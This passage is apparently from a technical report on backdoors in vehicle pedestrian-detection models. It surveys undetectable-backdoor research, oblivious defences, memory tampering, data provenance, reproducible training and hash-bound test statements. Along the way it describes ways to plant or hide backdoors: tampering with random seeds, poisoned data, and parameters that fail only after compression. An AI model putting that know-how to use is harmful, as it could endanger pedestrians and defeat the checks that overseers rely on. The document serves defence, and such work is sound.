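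The guarantee also describes what happens as networks grow, without specifying what size is large enough. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software. In the best case, their key flipped at least 99.9% of verdicts, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean networks. But their networks had at most 128 inputs, and the researchers do not claim that detection is hard at that size.

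Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the cosine version: an attacker without the key can fool the network at least as effectively as the trainer can with it. They constructed backdoors for deep networks that do give the trainer a large advantage, but the first layer must again be random and fixed, and the backdoor makes different inputs produce almost the same output rather than making similar inputs produce different ones.

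Choudhary and colleagues extended the proof to trained image classifiers, including ones for traffic signs. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the clean network that has random noise added, rather than with the clean network itself. They only conjecture that their own backdoors are impractical to detect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

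*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the inputs, and the model is accurate almost everywhere. An attacker may have chosen the input of interest, so the user queries the model at two random points on a line through that input, and never at the input itself. If the outputs at distances 2 and 4 from the input are 5 and 9, the answer at distance 0 must be 1. The user repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results.

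The method works because the attacker can't control the random points. It also magnifies the model's ordinary errors. In the basic version, it does so by a factor that grows with the number of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for functions such as shallow decision trees. These methods suit a simple sensor calibration much better than a pedestrian detector, because whether an image shows a pedestrian is far from a linear function of its pixels.

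Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested another approach: add random noise to the input several times and average the outputs. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the input less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a stronger trigger, and more noise makes the detector less accurate.

Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Choudhary and colleagues retrained their networks on 1% of the original training data. For ResNet-18 on traffic signs, the trigger's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9%, but two other networks kept rates of at least 99%. A backdoor in version B could therefore survive in version C if the maker starts retraining from B's parameters, as makers do to reduce negative flips. Starting again from random values would remove a backdoor hidden in B's parameters, but not one that comes from poisoned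 data. It would also cause more flips.

### Changes in memory

An attacker who has taken over another program on the ECU might be able to overwrite parameters while the car is driving. Radiation or a failing chip can also change them by accident. In the usual 32-bit format, 2 and 0 differ by a single bit. If that bit flips in the original toy detector's first weight, the score becomes x₂ − 1.5, which is never above −0.5, so the detector stops reporting anyone.

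Checks at startup can't detect later changes to the parameters, so the ECU needs to keep checking them while it runs. Hashing SMIRK's parameters takes about 0.3 seconds. If the ECU can use only 1% of its time for hashing, each full check takes 30 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 580 metres. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits immediately, and the ECU can prevent other programs from writing to the memory that holds the parameters.

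An attacker who controls the ECU's operating system may be able to switch off these protections or fake the result of the check. Faking the result is harder when a separate chip reads the memory directly. But even a perfect check only confirms that the parameters are still the approved ones, so it won't detect a backdoor that was already in version B when it was approved.

### Other defences and their limits

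Makers can keep signed records of where their data came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a coalition that sets standards for tracing digital media, describes records that link a model to the hashes of its parameter file and training data. These records would show whether somebody had altered a recording after the car made it. On the road, however, Parsons and Li's attack would manipulate the scene being recorded, so the recording would be genuine and the records would not reveal the attack.

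Once the maker has found a suspicious scene, it can use its records to find which versions it trained on that scene. It can also use them to limit how much any one source contributes. If it accepts at most 20 recordings from any one place, an attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned recordings must manipulate scenes in 50 places. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes how to calculate the most damage that a given number of poisoned examples could do, and tests the method on a network that predicts steering angles. The guarantee gets weaker as the number of poisoned examples rises, so limiting each source's contribution would make it more useful.

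A second team can repeat the training with the same data, code and random numbers, and check that it gets the same file. This would expose an insider who edited the parameters afterwards, but it would also reproduce the effects of poisoned data. The random numbers need protection too, because an attacker can plant the cosine backdoor by tampering with them alone. If a supplier trains the model, it and the carmaker can each choose a secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers, and then reveal the numbers and add them to get a starting value that neither could choose alone. Repeating the training doubles the computation, and getting exactly the same file can be difficult because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time.

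Independent testers won't find a backdoor with ordinary tests either, but they can try likely triggers, such as stickers and unusual clothing, and may not need to guess the exact one. *BadDreamer* (2026) tested a backdoor in a model that predicts how traffic will develop. The intended trigger, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, set it off in 86% of cases, and a rider in blue clothes set it off in 25%.

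Conventional code around the detector can limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody finds it. If the brake logic stops for any solid object in the car's path, mistaking a pedestrian for a car matters less. The car could also brake for objects that only the radar detects, though it would then make more needless stops. Version A could keep running alongside B and add its own detections, which would protect people whom a backdoor in B hides, unless A has the same backdoor. An attacker can still cause any harm that the code permits, such as needless braking within the allowed force and duration.

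### Tying test results to the file

The people who sign a file should check that its hash matches the tested one, but a dishonest insider could skip that check. The car can make the comparison itself if the testing team signs a test statement that names the exact hash of the tested parameters. It then installs a file only if

hash of the file = hash in the release instruction = hash in the test statement

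Suppose version B has passed its tests after the carmaker collected more images in good light. The testing team signs this statement:

| Entry | Value for version B | What the car checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter file | Hash 7c1f… | The received file has the same hash |
| Confidence threshold and image settings | Hash a902… | Its own settings have the same hash |
| Hardware and code | ECU type 12, code 8.3 | Both match its own |
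| Test plan | Plan 6, compared with version A | The plan isn't older than the oldest one it accepts |
| Result | Pass | The result is a pass |

The car also checks the test statement's signature, using a different public key from the one for release instructions. If an insider on the release team replaces B with another file, they can sign a release instruction for the new file's hash but have no test statement for it, so the car refuses the file. This works only if the two teams keep their keys separate.

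If the insider submits the backdoored file for testing and it passes, the file gets a genuine statement. The maker could therefore require further statements about the same hash, for example that a second team has repeated the training. The car can't check the work behind these statements, so each is only as reliable as that work.

Test results for a file don't cover a compressed version of it. Suppose the testing team approves the 30-megabyte file, and engineers then store each parameter in one byte instead of four. The new file is 7.5 megabytes and has a different hash, so the car rejects it. This is the right outcome, because rounding can turn a detection into a miss, as it did in the toy detector. Since rounding is predictable, an insider could also choose parameters that behave well until someone compresses them.

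Under time pressure, somebody might copy the original file's test results into a new statement for the compressed file. The car would then accept a file that nobody had tested. The maker should test the compressed file and sign a statement for it. If the maker supplies three types of ECU with different files, it needs three statements. Lossless compression doesn't cause this problem, because the car can recover the original file exactly and check its hash.

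Some ECUs rearrange the parameters when they load them, so the hash of the copy in memory differs from that of the file. For these ECUs, the testing team can hash the copy in its test ECU's memory and add that hash to the statement. The car can then check its own copy against that hash while driving.
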